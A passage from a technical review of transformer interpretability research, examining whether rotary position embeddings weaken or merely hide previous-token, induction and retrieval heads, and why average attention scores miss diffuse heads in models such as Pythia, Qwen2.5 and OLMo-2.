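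Much of that reduction came from features that had stopped activating, which made up 80–95% of each dictionary. Among the remaining features, the mask removed 80–90% of combinations. The attention patterns remained accurate, but many features were hard to interpret, and they were active more often than features from ordinary autoencoders.

In one of the clearest combinations, which involved an attention sink, a query feature active on many tokens interacted strongly with a key feature active only on the start token. The researchers suggest that this interaction makes a head attend to the start token when it has no other function to perform.

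The method was tested on three layers of GPT-2 small and on no rotary model. The first stage should transfer easily to rotary models, because one can rebuild the queries and keys before rotation and then rotate them as usual. The second stage is harder to transfer, because each combination of features would have a different strength at every offset.

For a fully rotated head with 64 dimensions, 64 numbers per combination, two for each coordinate pair, would be enough to calculate the strength at any offset. In a layer the size of GPT-2 small's, that comes to about 4.4 billion numbers before masking. The researchers had already said that, even without rotation, the size of the unmasked table could be an obstacle to using the method on larger models.

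## Does rotary encoding weaken the circuit or only hide it?

A rotary model can score low on the tests for previous-token and induction heads either because its circuit is weaker or formed later in training, or because the tests miss a circuit that works normally. A weak circuit should also make the model worse at continuing patterns, but a hidden one should not.

There is some evidence that rotary encoding both weakens the circuit and hides it. In two-layer models with rotary embeddings, the circuit forms later and needs more varied training data, but it still forms. Tests based on the static QK matrix can miss a working rotary head. There is much less evidence for large models, because none of the studies below compares large models that differ only in how they encode position.

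### A task that allows memorisation

In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a synthetic classification task. Each input has eight items, each followed by its label, and then a final item whose label the model must predict. The items are vectors that cluster around $K$ class centres, and the classes share 32 labels. During training, at least one of the eight labelled items belongs to the same class as the final item.

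The two-head circuit suits this task. A previous-token head can copy each item into the position of the label that follows it, and an induction head can then find the label whose item resembles the final one. But a model could also memorise which label belongs to which class, so the researchers tested the models on classes absent from training and on familiar classes with swapped labels, where memorised answers would be wrong.

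Memorising gets harder with more classes, and the circuit becomes more useful when classes recur within an input. The researchers combine these two factors into a measure of data complexity, $K\sqrt{B}$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $B$ is the number of times each class in an input appears. With 8,192 classes, raising $B$ from 1 to 4 doubles the complexity.

Rotary models were less accurate on these tests than models with absolute positions across the data settings. Their attention maps also showed fainter previous-token and induction heads. The gap narrowed as data complexity rose, and with eight examples per input both kinds of model could reach near-perfect accuracy. The researchers trained every model until it converged, so too little training alone doesn't explain the gap at low complexity.

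They suggest that rotation lacks the discrete cues about offsets that absolute positions provide. They didn't test this, and their other results make it unlikely that rotation alone is responsible. Models with ALiBi, which doesn't use rotation, performed about as poorly as rotary ones, and models that combined rotary embeddings with absolute positions fell in between. Barbero and colleagues proved that a rotary head can represent previous-token attention on its own, so any difficulty must lie in learning it.

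Competition with memorisation may explain part of the gap. The circuit and memorisation both lower the training loss, so if the circuit forms slowly, the model may have memorised most of the training classes before the circuit becomes useful. Huang and colleagues describe this competition but don't test whether it accounts for the effect of rotary embeddings.

### Weak heads or low scores?

Huang and colleagues note that diffuse attention can make the circuit hard to see, particularly in rotary models, so they also measured it numerically. One measure is the usual previous-token score. Another, induction strength, is the average attention from the final item to the labels of matching examples:

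$$\text{IndStrength} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal P} A_{\text{final},\,j},$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of positions just after examples of the same class.

Across training runs on the basic task, accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the previous-token score in the first layer and at 0.61 with induction strength in the second. Together, these two measures explained about 91% of the variation in accuracy in a regression. This favours the view that low scores reflect weak circuits, since accuracy would not track the scores so closely if the circuits were only hidden. However, the analysis pools runs with different data and architectures. It doesn't show whether a rotary model and an absolute-position model with the same score would have the same accuracy, which we would need to know to rule out hiding.

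The measures are averages of attention weights, so they have the same weakness as the usual detectors when attention is diffuse. The model classifies an item correctly as long as the right label scores higher than each of the others. Suppose a head puts 30% of its attention on the right label and 10% on each of the other seven. If it copies all labels equally strongly, the right label still scores highest, but the induction strength is only 0.3. The measure also falls when there are more matching examples, and with four of them, even a perfect head can't score above 0.25.

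In a second version of the task, each example had two items before its label, standing in for two kinds of data such as text and images. The rotary model's attention was again more diffuse, but it still peaked at the correct label. Knocking out the strongest previous-token head reduced accuracy from 97% to 20%, and knocking out the strongest induction head reduced it to 6%, about chance for 16 labels. The paper's standard model is rotary, but the paper doesn't specify the position scheme for the knockout test. If the test used that model, the model relied on the circuit for nearly all its accuracy, even though the circuit looks blurred on an attention map.

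The same measures also found useful heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a rotary model for text and images with 576 heads. On a task with two possible answers, its accuracy was 74%. Removing the top five previous-token heads lowered this to 65%, removing the top five induction heads lowered it to 58%, and removing both sets lowered it to 56%. The test had only 50 questions, so the drop from 74% to 65% is about four or five questions. The researchers also don't report the effect of removing ten random heads. The results suggest that attention scores can find parts of the circuit in a rotary model of this size, but they don't show how much of it the scores miss.

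### Tasks that require the circuit

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* includes a training experiment that makes memorisation useless. Each sequence has its own random rule for which token follows which, so a model can predict the next token only by looking at what followed the current one earlier in the sequence. One token in ten is noise. Li trained two-layer attention-only models on this task, using five random seeds for each design, and recorded when the circuit formed.

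Some models had an extra constraint that either made the static QK matrix symmetric or suppressed the imaginary parts of the rotary weights, the parts that let a head treat backward and forward offsets differently.

| Position scheme | Constraint | Steps until the circuit formed | Slowdown from the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | none | 600 | – |
| Absolute | symmetric static matrix | 1,740 | 2.9 times |
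| Rotary | none | 940 | – |
| Rotary | symmetric static matrix | about 1,560 | 1.7 times |
| Rotary | imaginary parts suppressed | about 1,300 | 1.4 times |

Without constraints, rotary models took 57% longer to form the circuit, and every rotary run was slower than every absolute-position run. Even so, all the designs ended with strong previous-token and induction heads and reached the lowest loss the task allowed.

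The comparison also changed when Li forced the static matrix to be symmetric. The absolute-position models were then at least as slow as the rotary ones. The fastest solution for absolute positions seems to need an asymmetric matrix, whereas a rotary head can encode direction through the rotation.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, rule out memorisation in another way. Their inputs are sequences of independent random vectors $e_1,\dots,e_T$. They pick a hidden position $t_0$ and generate a query and a target:

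$$e = C e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W_V\, e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise, and $C$ and $W_V$ are fixed matrices. The query $e$ resembles the vector at $t_0$, and the model must output a transformed copy of the next vector. Nothing else marks the matching position, and the vectors are new each time.

In a two-layer model with the Llama 3 architecture, the loss stayed flat and then fell suddenly, just as the previous-token and induction scores rose from near chance to nearly 1. The researchers also varied the settings for models with the Llama 3 and GPT-2 architectures, using up to 32 layers and 1,024 context vectors. Some settings delayed the change or prevented the model from learning the task, but both scores were high in every model that learned it.

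The Llama 3 architecture uses rotary embeddings, so this is good evidence that rotary models can form circuits that the usual attention scores detect clearly. It doesn't show whether rotary models form these circuits as quickly as GPT-2-style models do.

The task may also encourage unusually sharp attention. The target is a vector, so mixing in any of the other random vectors adds to the error. Gonon and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified model with a fixed previous-token head. Under several technical conditions, training that drives the error to zero makes attention concentrate more and more on the correct match. Choosing the right label doesn't require such sharp attention, so a high score on this task doesn't guarantee a high score on ordinary text.

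### Pythia during training

Real language models can memorise many patterns, but they also see far more varied data than toy models. Li also used checkpoints of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m to track the head that became the main previous-token head in each model. In both models, its previous-token score rose from about 0.01 at the start to 0.37 at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction appeared during the same period.

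By step 1,000, Pythia had seen about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. The strongest previous-token head in these rotary models was therefore not weak, and it did not form late enough to matter for the finished model. Li had no matching Pythia with absolute positions, so we can't rule out that the circuit would have formed even earlier without rotation. But if rotation slowed it by the same ratio as in the toy models, the delay would be only a few hundred of the 143,000 training steps.

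The weights were much less useful for identifying the head during this period. At step 512, when the head already put more than a third of its attention on the previous token, it ranked in the bottom 4% of heads by rope_imag_frac, the share of a head's rotary content that is directional. By step 1,000 it was in the top 10%. The other weight statistic, $D_{\text{head}}$, took longer to become useful because its median over all heads fell mostly after the first 4 billion tokens. Before the circuit formed, Li couldn't reliably tell from either statistic which head would become the previous-token head.

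The toy models with symmetric static matrices are a clearer case of hiding. Their previous-token heads had almost no asymmetry in the static matrix, yet their scores varied with offset as they do in unconstrained rotary heads. Someone who looked only at the static matrix would conclude that these heads couldn't distinguish backward from forward offsets. Li produced them with a training penalty, and previous-token heads in trained language models are much less symmetric, so this shows that complete hiding is possible, not that it is common. The heads still had high attention scores, so they were hidden only from tests on the weights.

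### One head that does the positional work

Rotary embeddings can also make positional heads easier to find. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer models to estimate the distance between two trigger words in a random sequence. The rotary model learned fastest and had the highest test accuracy. Models with absolute positions came second, while those with ALiBi did poorly.

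The researchers then removed one head at a time. In the rotary model, removing one particular head in the first layer lowered accuracy by about 60 percentage points, while removing any other made little difference. They call this the "single-head deposit pattern". It didn't appear in a model without position encoding, or in a rotary model that they trained to count trigger words regardless of position.

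One rotated head also seems to be enough for the distance task, since accuracy stayed close to its best when the researchers applied rotation to only one or two heads. When they added absolute position vectors to the input, the heads in the first layer contributed more evenly, but a dominant head appeared in a deeper layer.

The paper explains the pattern with a proof about the learning signal. Under idealised assumptions about early training, if one head starts with a small advantage on this task, its lead in learning signal grows exponentially as the signal passes back to earlier layers. The other heads are then under little pressure to learn the same skill. These assumptions may not hold in a large language model.

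A head like this should stand out in a head-by-head scan, but averaging over the whole layer could hide it. If one of a layer's eight heads attends entirely to the previous token and the other seven ignore it, the layer's average attention to the previous token is only 0.125. The deposit pattern therefore makes it less likely that rotation hides positional processing by spreading it across heads.

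That may depend on the architecture. Gu and colleagues also tried multi-head latent attention, a DeepSeek design that gives each head a rotated part and an unrotated part. No single head was indispensable any more, and accuracy on the distance task fell only from 93% to 88%. But leaving some dimensions unrotated doesn't always distribute a task across heads. Pythia's heads are also partly unrotated, yet one previous-token head in Pythia-410m mattered far more than the rest when Li removed the heads' imaginary parts.

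Rotary embeddings hurt performance on the classification task that Huang and colleagues used but helped on a task about distance, so they don't make positional skills harder to learn in general. But measuring the distance between two words is a different skill from induction, and Gu and colleagues didn't test for induction heads.

### Retrieval heads in larger models

Retrieval heads are the most similar to induction heads of the attention heads that researchers have studied in models with at least 7 billion parameters while considering rotary encoding. An induction head matches the current token to an earlier copy. A retrieval head attends to information far back in the text that the model needs to answer a question, whether or not the current token has appeared before. A head could do both, but showing that it does one doesn't establish that it does the other.

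*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) looked for retrieval heads in four open models. Each test hid a sentence containing a random passphrase in a long passage and asked for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of tests, the token it attended to most at the point where the answer begins was in the hidden sentence.

| Model | Rotary base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
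|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The number of retrieval heads doesn't fall from the top of the table to the bottom, as it should if a larger base prevented them from forming. But the models also differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture, and the two with the same base have very different counts. All four use rotary embeddings, so comparing them can't show what would happen without rotation.

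Removing all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 reduced recall of the passphrase from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, removing 58 retrieval heads reduced recall to 58%. Some of these heads may also perform induction. The hidden sentence begins "The secret passphrase is", and if a model starts its answer with the same words, an induction head could supply the passphrase that follows. Bayram doesn't test how much the retrieval and induction heads overlap.

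The timing of retrieval heads and previous-token heads suggests that they are at least partly separate. Across 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2, the number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. Previous-token heads formed after roughly a thousandth as many tokens, but in a different model, Pythia. The size of the jump in OLMo-2 is hard to interpret because the finished model has only 87 retrieval heads in the main comparison, and Bayram says that counts vary only modestly with context length and threshold.

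Mistral-7B is the best example of a detector hiding a normal mechanism. Bayram removed the slowest-rotating dimensions from half of its apparent retrieval heads, and recall fell by only about 20 percentage points. Removing them from the same number of supposedly unrelated heads reduced recall to 58.5%, so retrieval seemed to be spread throughout the model. A stricter detector, which measured attention to the passphrase from each token of the answer, picked out a different but overlapping set of heads. With this set, the same intervention eliminated recall, while applying it to the comparison heads had no effect. The first detector had chosen many of the wrong heads. This was a single run, and it concerns retrieval rather than induction, but it shows how an imperfect attention test can make a compact mechanism look diffuse.

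### A real cost at long distance

Rotation seems to reduce the number of dimensions a head can use at long range. As the distance between a query and a key varies over thousands of tokens, the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions turn through every angle. They may raise the score at one distance and lower it at another, so they can't reliably help with a match whose distance isn't known in advance.

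Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, tested this by training a small model with a single attention head to retrieve values from random sets, both with and without rotation. With rotation, the model learned small weights for the fast-rotating dimensions, and removing those dimensions barely changed the loss. This pattern did not appear without rotation.

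They also masked dimensions in the retrieval heads of three large models with 128 dimensions per head. The models had to answer questions using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with no masking | Fastest 32 dimensions masked | Slowest 32 dimensions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

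A quarter of each head's dimensions therefore contributed almost nothing to this task. In Llama and OLMo, masking the 16 slowest-rotating dimensions hurt performance less when the answer was in the last document, close to the question, as expected if those dimensions matter most at long range.

Bayram repeated the test on OLMo-2 with a better control. Removing the slowest 32 dimensions from the model's top 30 retrieval heads reduced recall from 100% to 17.5%, but removing 32 random dimensions reduced it only to 98%.

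An induction head may have a similar limitation, because it also has to match content at any distance and, as Bento's results suggest, relies mostly on slow pairs. With fewer useful dimensions, it might tell fewer tokens apart. The head can still work, since OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 both had perfect recall over 4,096 tokens before any intervention. A previous-token head avoids this limitation because its target is always one step back.

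### How far each claim holds

The claim that rotary embeddings weaken or delay the circuit has good support only in two-layer models on synthetic tasks. Even there, the lasting loss of accuracy appeared only when the model could memorise and the training data wasn't varied enough. The Pythia results make a serious delay unlikely at 160 to 410 million parameters. At 3 billion parameters and above, rotary models have working heads, but the evidence doesn't show whether rotation weakens them. Barbero and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with and without rotation, but they didn't include absolute positions or measure induction.

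Rotary encoding can hide a circuit from tests that use the static QK matrix. This follows from the algebra of rotation and can happen in a model of any size. Tests that use attention patterns don't have this problem, but they can still miss diffuse heads. The Mistral result shows that a similar error can happen at 7 billion parameters, though none of these studies has shown it for induction heads at that size.

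A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in position encoding, one rotary and one absolute, and compare them at checkpoints where they are equally good at induction. If the rotary model had lower attention scores at those checkpoints, the scores would be an underestimate of its circuit's strength. If the scores matched but the rotary model needed more training to reach them, rotary encoding would be slowing the circuit's formation.

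## Why do attention-pattern scores miss diffuse heads?

The previous-token and induction scores average a head's attention to a chosen target, so a head can favour the right token and still score low. Its attention may be spread over several tokens, it may attend to the target only on some tokens, or most of its attention may go to the start token. A threshold on the score rejects these heads along with heads that ignore the target.

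### Three patterns that lower the score

A head can split its attention between the right token and others nearby. *Not all induction heads are created equal* (Saanum and Schulz, 2025) compares induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. Head 7 attended to the token after each earlier copy of the current token, and also to other tokens around that copy.

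Head 4 divided its attention roughly equally among all the earlier repetitions. By the seventh repetition there are six of these, so each target can get at most about 0.17 of the attention. Head 4 would pass a score that sums the attention to all the copies, but it would fail one that counts only the latest copy at a threshold of 0.3. Head 6, which preferred the first repetition, would also fail the latest-copy score, while head 1, which preferred the most recent, would pass. Saanum and Schulz show attention maps for these heads but don't report their induction scores.

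A head can also do different things on different tokens. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an interactive tool for browsing attention patterns to study one such head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. This early head attends from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also attends from the end of a year to its beginning (the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776") and from the end of a long word to its beginning. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours.

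In the year example, the target is the previous token. Suppose a head gives the previous token 90% of its attention on a tenth of all tokens, and 2% on the rest. Its previous-token score is only 0.11, although its attention is sharp wherever the behaviour applies. Finding out where the behaviour applies can be hard. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head they studied attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither its attention patterns nor its features had shown.

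Finally, a head may put much of its attention on a sink, which leaves less for other tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five Pythia models, the average head gave between 29% and 49% of its attention to the start token.

Calculating entropy at each position before averaging can help tell these patterns apart. A head that spreads its attention over neighbouring tokens has high entropy at most positions. A head with several sharp behaviours has low entropy wherever one of them applies, even if its average pattern looks blurred. A head that attends mainly to a sink token also has low entropy, so one needs to check which token receives the attention.

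### The same preference at two scales

The two-frequency head from the earlier worked example shows how much an attention-pattern score can depend on the size of the queries and keys. Before the softmax, the head's score at offset $\Delta$ is $\cos(\Delta-1)+\cos(0.3(\Delta-1))$. The table shows the softmax of these scores over eight tokens, before and after multiplying every score by 4, as doubling the length of every query and key would do.

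| Offset | Score | Attention at scale 1 | Attention at scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 (the previous token) | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.37 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the head fails at scale 1 and passes at scale 4, although it ranks the eight tokens in the same order at both scales. A diffuse head can also fail a fixed threshold just because the prompt is longer. With 16 tokens instead of eight, the previous token's share of attention falls to 0.26 at scale 1 but stays at 0.78 at scale 4.

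The lower score reflects a difference in what the head copies. At scale 1, the head writes a blend that weights the previous token only 1.7 times as much as the current token or the one two steps back. An induction head reading that blend would find its best match in the right place, but the positions on either side would also match strongly. A later head can sharpen such a signal, as one in GPT-2 does when it combines several weaker previous-token heads. The score alone can't show whether this happens.

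### How studies draw the line

Cheng and colleagues counted a head as favouring an offset if its attention there averaged at least 0.1, while Crosbie and Shutova reported induction heads scoring 0.3 or higher. Makou and colleagues use a different threshold for each role and specify when a head counts as diffuse.

Their prompts contain five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. With the start token, that makes 22 tokens, and the model should continue with the target word. They measure each head's attention from the last token and assign roles as follows:

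1. They measure average attention to the previous token, to the start token and to the earlier copy of the current token. The thresholds are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.15.
2. They divide each value by its threshold. A head gets a role if it passes that role's threshold and the result is at least 1.5 times the next highest.
3. If no role dominates in this way, they call the head diffuse when its entropy is 3.0 bits or more.
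4. If its entropy is lower, the head gets its highest-scoring role, provided it passes the threshold for it. Otherwise they call it diffuse as well.

| Model | Heads | Sink | Diffuse | Previous-token | Earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410m | 384 | 62.8% | 28.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Pythia-1b | 128 | 56.2% | 32.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
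| Pythia-1.4b | 384 | 67.2% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

The share of previous-token heads falls from 22.9% in the smallest model to 4.4% in the largest, but their number doesn't fall with it. The five models have 11, 20, 24, 11 and 17 of these heads. Larger models mostly have more heads of other kinds, so a rule that picks a fixed percentage of heads would behave very differently in each model.

Makou and colleagues call the last category "induction", but it measures attention to the earlier copy itself. A standard induction head attends to the token *after* that copy, so the rules have no category for it, and it would count as diffuse even if it put 90% of its attention on the correct token. They therefore counted heads with the standard pattern separately and found that 100 of the 1,088 heads put more than 0.15 of their attention on the correct token. Using this target instead of the earlier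 copy changed the labels of about 13% of heads.

A strong sink can also keep a previous-token head from being labeled as one. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to the start token and 25% to the previous token. It passes both thresholds, but neither role dominates. If the other 35% is spread evenly over the remaining 20 tokens, the entropy is 3.1 bits and the head is labeled "diffuse". If that 35% is spread evenly over four tokens, the entropy is 2.3 bits and the head is labeled "sink". The head doesn't get the previous-token label in either case, although the previous token receives more attention than any token except the start token.

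The effect of the 3.0-bit limit also depends on prompt length. Even attention over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.0 bits, so on an eight-token prompt a head reaches the limit only if it attends perfectly evenly. On a 1,000-token prompt, a head that puts 70% of its attention on one token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 3.9 bits, so it would count as diffuse under a limit based on entropy alone.

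These labels aren't very stable for individual heads. Halving or doubling the role thresholds changed 7–35% of them, and drawing new words for the prompts changed 13–23% even with the thresholds fixed. The broader finding was more stable. Makou and colleagues ran an automated search for the copying circuit on five sets of prompts and compared the heads found in all five searches with the rest. Previous-token heads were over-represented among the heads found every time, at every threshold they tried, though not always significantly.

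The core also supports the low threshold for standard induction heads. In Pythia-1.4b, it contained only 31% of all heads but included all 25 heads that put more than 0.15 of their attention on the correct token. Across the models, heads with the standard pattern had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. A cutoff of 0.15 can therefore pick out heads that belong to the circuit. Makou and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 heads would fail a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.5.

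### Fuzzy induction heads

An induction head may also score low because it matches related tokens instead of identical ones. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. The head's attention can be sharp, but it falls on a token that the score doesn't count as a target.

In one poem, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction can't explain this, because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. QK attribution showed that a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line interacted with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would, differing only in that its matching was fuzzy.

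Other heads matched words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Early-layer heads often copied literally, while fuzzier matching was more common in the middle layers. Unlike the concept-level heads that Feucht and colleagues described, these fuzzy heads match loosely but copy the exact token they find.

Luger and colleagues note that their induction score doesn't measure fuzzy induction, since it counts only matches between identical tokens. They calculated it on ordinary text and don't report scores on random tokens. A random sequence contains few rhymes at the ends of lines and no lists or translated sentences, so a head that depends on these should score low on random tokens too.

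Some fuzzy heads would still pass the random-token test, because an exact repeat can also be the closest match. The poetry head performed ordinary induction on a repeated "I'm", and the head that Olsson and colleagues found aligning words across three languages also scored highly. So a head with a high score may still do fuzzy matching, and some induction heads may score low.

Sometimes you can't tell from the tokens what a head is matching. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied Zambian features to the "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

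The head seems to connect places that don't belong together. In 185 test sentences that each listed four cities from the named country and one foreign city, the country's token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. Many of the head's examples in ordinary text fit this description less clearly, and the researchers say they understand the head only partly. A detector that defines its target by comparing tokens would have no basis for selecting that "a".

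### Does the attention design matter?

The newer models that share keys between groups of heads also share values, a design called grouped-query attention. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. Both use rotary position embeddings. One test used random sequences in which a single token reappears at the end. It measured how many heads had to be removed, one after another, to do 80% of the possible damage to the model's prediction.

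| Model | Attention | Score of the top head | Removals for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | multi-head | 0.88 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | multi-head | 0.77 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | grouped-query | 0.91 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | grouped-query | 0.97 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | grouped-query | 0.87 | 6 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits into fewer heads. But the number of removals measures how a behaviour is shared among heads, not how widely each head spreads its attention. The top-head scores come closer to measuring that spread. They appear to be attention weights on the induction target, since Pythia-160M scores 0.67 even though removing 20 of its heads did no meaningful damage. If so, every model in the table has at least one sharp induction head, and the two designs differ only slightly.

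The removal counts may also not be comparable. Six query heads share each set of values in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and seven do in the other two Qwen models, so removing one set affects all the heads that share it. In a separate test of factual recall, the most important head in each Qwen model was the first of its group. This would happen if removing any head disabled its whole group and ties went to the first head. If the induction test worked the same way, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could have disabled up to 42 query heads, more than the 28 removed from Pythia-6.9B.

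Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. Another reason for caution is that Pythia-160M did much worse than chance on this induction test. Venkatesh concludes that it has no working induction heads, but Makou and colleagues found that the same model copied the right word 93–98% of the time when five words were repeated instead of one.

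DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention splits each head into rotated and unrotated parts and compresses keys and values through a small vector that all heads share. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and scored its 192 heads on short children's stories. The three best previous-token heads scored between 0.95 and 0.97. As in Pythia-410m, rotating only 16 of each head's 64 dimensions was enough for very sharp attention to the previous token.

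The five best induction heads were all in the same layer and scored only 0.19 to 0.25, so the model has five induction heads at a threshold of 0.15 and none at 0.3. The low scores may come from the test rather than the model's design. In a story, the word that followed an earlier "the" is often a bad guess for the word after the current one, so even a good induction head could score low because it attends elsewhere. S and colleagues didn't score the heads on repeated random tokens or train a matching model with standard attention. They suggest that the shared vector pushes induction heads into one layer, but they can't test this with a single model.

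### Repairing the scores

Several simple changes can make a score less dependent on sharp attention. The table shows the results of applying some of them to the eight-token example, compared with the results for completely even attention.

| Measure | Scale 1 | Scale 4 | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Attention to offsets 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
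| Attention at offset 1 divided by attention at offset 2 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Previous token's score before the softmax, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.57 | 1.57 | undefined |

**A profile by offset** shows the average attention at every offset. It reveals a peak at the previous token even when the peak is low, and it shows whether the head attends to that token in particular or just to everything nearby. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* and Cheng and colleagues both used such profiles. For induction heads, the method works only when the target is always the same distance away, as in repeated random sequences. In ordinary text, the distance varies, so the peak disappears.

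**A local-window score** adds up the attention over several neighbouring tokens. S and colleagues used a five-token window alongside the usual previous-token score. A window would detect the diffuse head in the example, and a window around the induction target would suit Saanum and Schulz's head 7. But a local-window score can't distinguish a previous-token head from one that attends to the current token or to the token three steps back. With short prompts it also needs a high threshold, because uniform attention scores 0.63 in the example.

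**Scores before the softmax** show the preference without the effect of scale. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change its attention pattern, so what matters is the difference between the target's score and the others for that query. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation gives 1.57 at both scales. But it would also give 1.57 at a scale of 0.01, where the previous token receives 12.7% of the attention instead of the 12.5% it would get by chance. The result is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much the preference affects attention.

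**Renormalising without the sink** asks how a head divides the attention that it doesn't give to the start token. If the start token is at position 1, the new weight is

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{i1}}.$$

This is what the softmax would give if the start token weren't available. The head that gave 40% of its attention to the start token and 25% to the previous token now scores 0.42. But a head that gives 99% to the start token and 0.6% to the previous token would score 0.6, although it copies almost nothing from the previous token. Also requiring a minimum amount of attention outside the sink could guard against this. None of the studies discussed here tests whether renormalising the scores identifies more working heads, or measures how many idle sink heads it lets through.

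**Positional and symbolic scores** drop the fixed target altogether. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* defines a head as positional on a given input if its scores before the softmax stay in place when the earlier tokens swap positions. A head is symbolic if the scores move with the tokens. Let $\delta_{\text{pos}}$ and $\delta_{\text{sym}}$ be the changes in score that violate each definition. Averaging their squares over every position and every possible reordering gives a limit on how much the scores $s$ can vary:

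$$\operatorname{Var}(s) \le \overline{\delta_{\text{pos}}^2} + \overline{\delta_{\text{sym}}^2}.$$

If a head fits both definitions, both terms are zero, so all the earlier tokens have the same score and attention is spread evenly over them. If a head almost fits both, its attention is nearly even.

The researchers apply this idea to real models by dividing a prompt into blocks and averaging the attention within each block. They then swap two blocks and use cosine similarity to check whether attention stayed in place or followed the tokens. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so a weak but consistent preference can still count. If each block were a single token, the two-frequency head would have a perfect positional score at both scales.

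The symbolic score would be less helpful for a diffuse positional head. Swapping the tokens at offsets 1 and 2 would give a score of 0.26 at scale 4 but almost 0.9 at scale 1, where attention to the two tokens is already similar. The diffuse head can therefore look like one with no preference. Larger blocks cause another problem because a previous-token head's whole peak falls inside the last block. They may also blur the contribution of the fastest rotary pair, which completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. The paper found that the highest frequencies were associated with high scores on both measures, and averaging over blocks could partly explain this.

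These scores are most useful for a positional head whose target changes from token to token. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer rotary model on sequences in which a number says how many steps to go back. The head should attend two tokens back from a 2 and four tokens back from a 4. A profile by offset would mix these targets and look diffuse, but the positional score stays high because the query's number sets the distance, regardless of which token is at that distance.

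At the start of training, the heads attended almost evenly and had high scores on both measures. By the time accuracy peaked, they had become clearly positional or symbolic. In this model, diffuse attention was a sign that a head hadn't yet learned its task. But Urrutia and colleagues gave each layer only one head, so the model couldn't divide a task among heads in the same layer, as a standard language model can.

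## How can a behaviour spread over several heads be recovered?

Scoring heads one at a time works badly when several share a behaviour. Suppose six heads in a layer each put 20% of their attention on the previous token, and all copy the same information from it with equal strength. Together they write as much about the previous token as two heads at 60% would. But none of the six reaches a 30% threshold, and removing any one of them takes away only a sixth of the signal. A researcher who scored or removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that the layer has no previous-token head.

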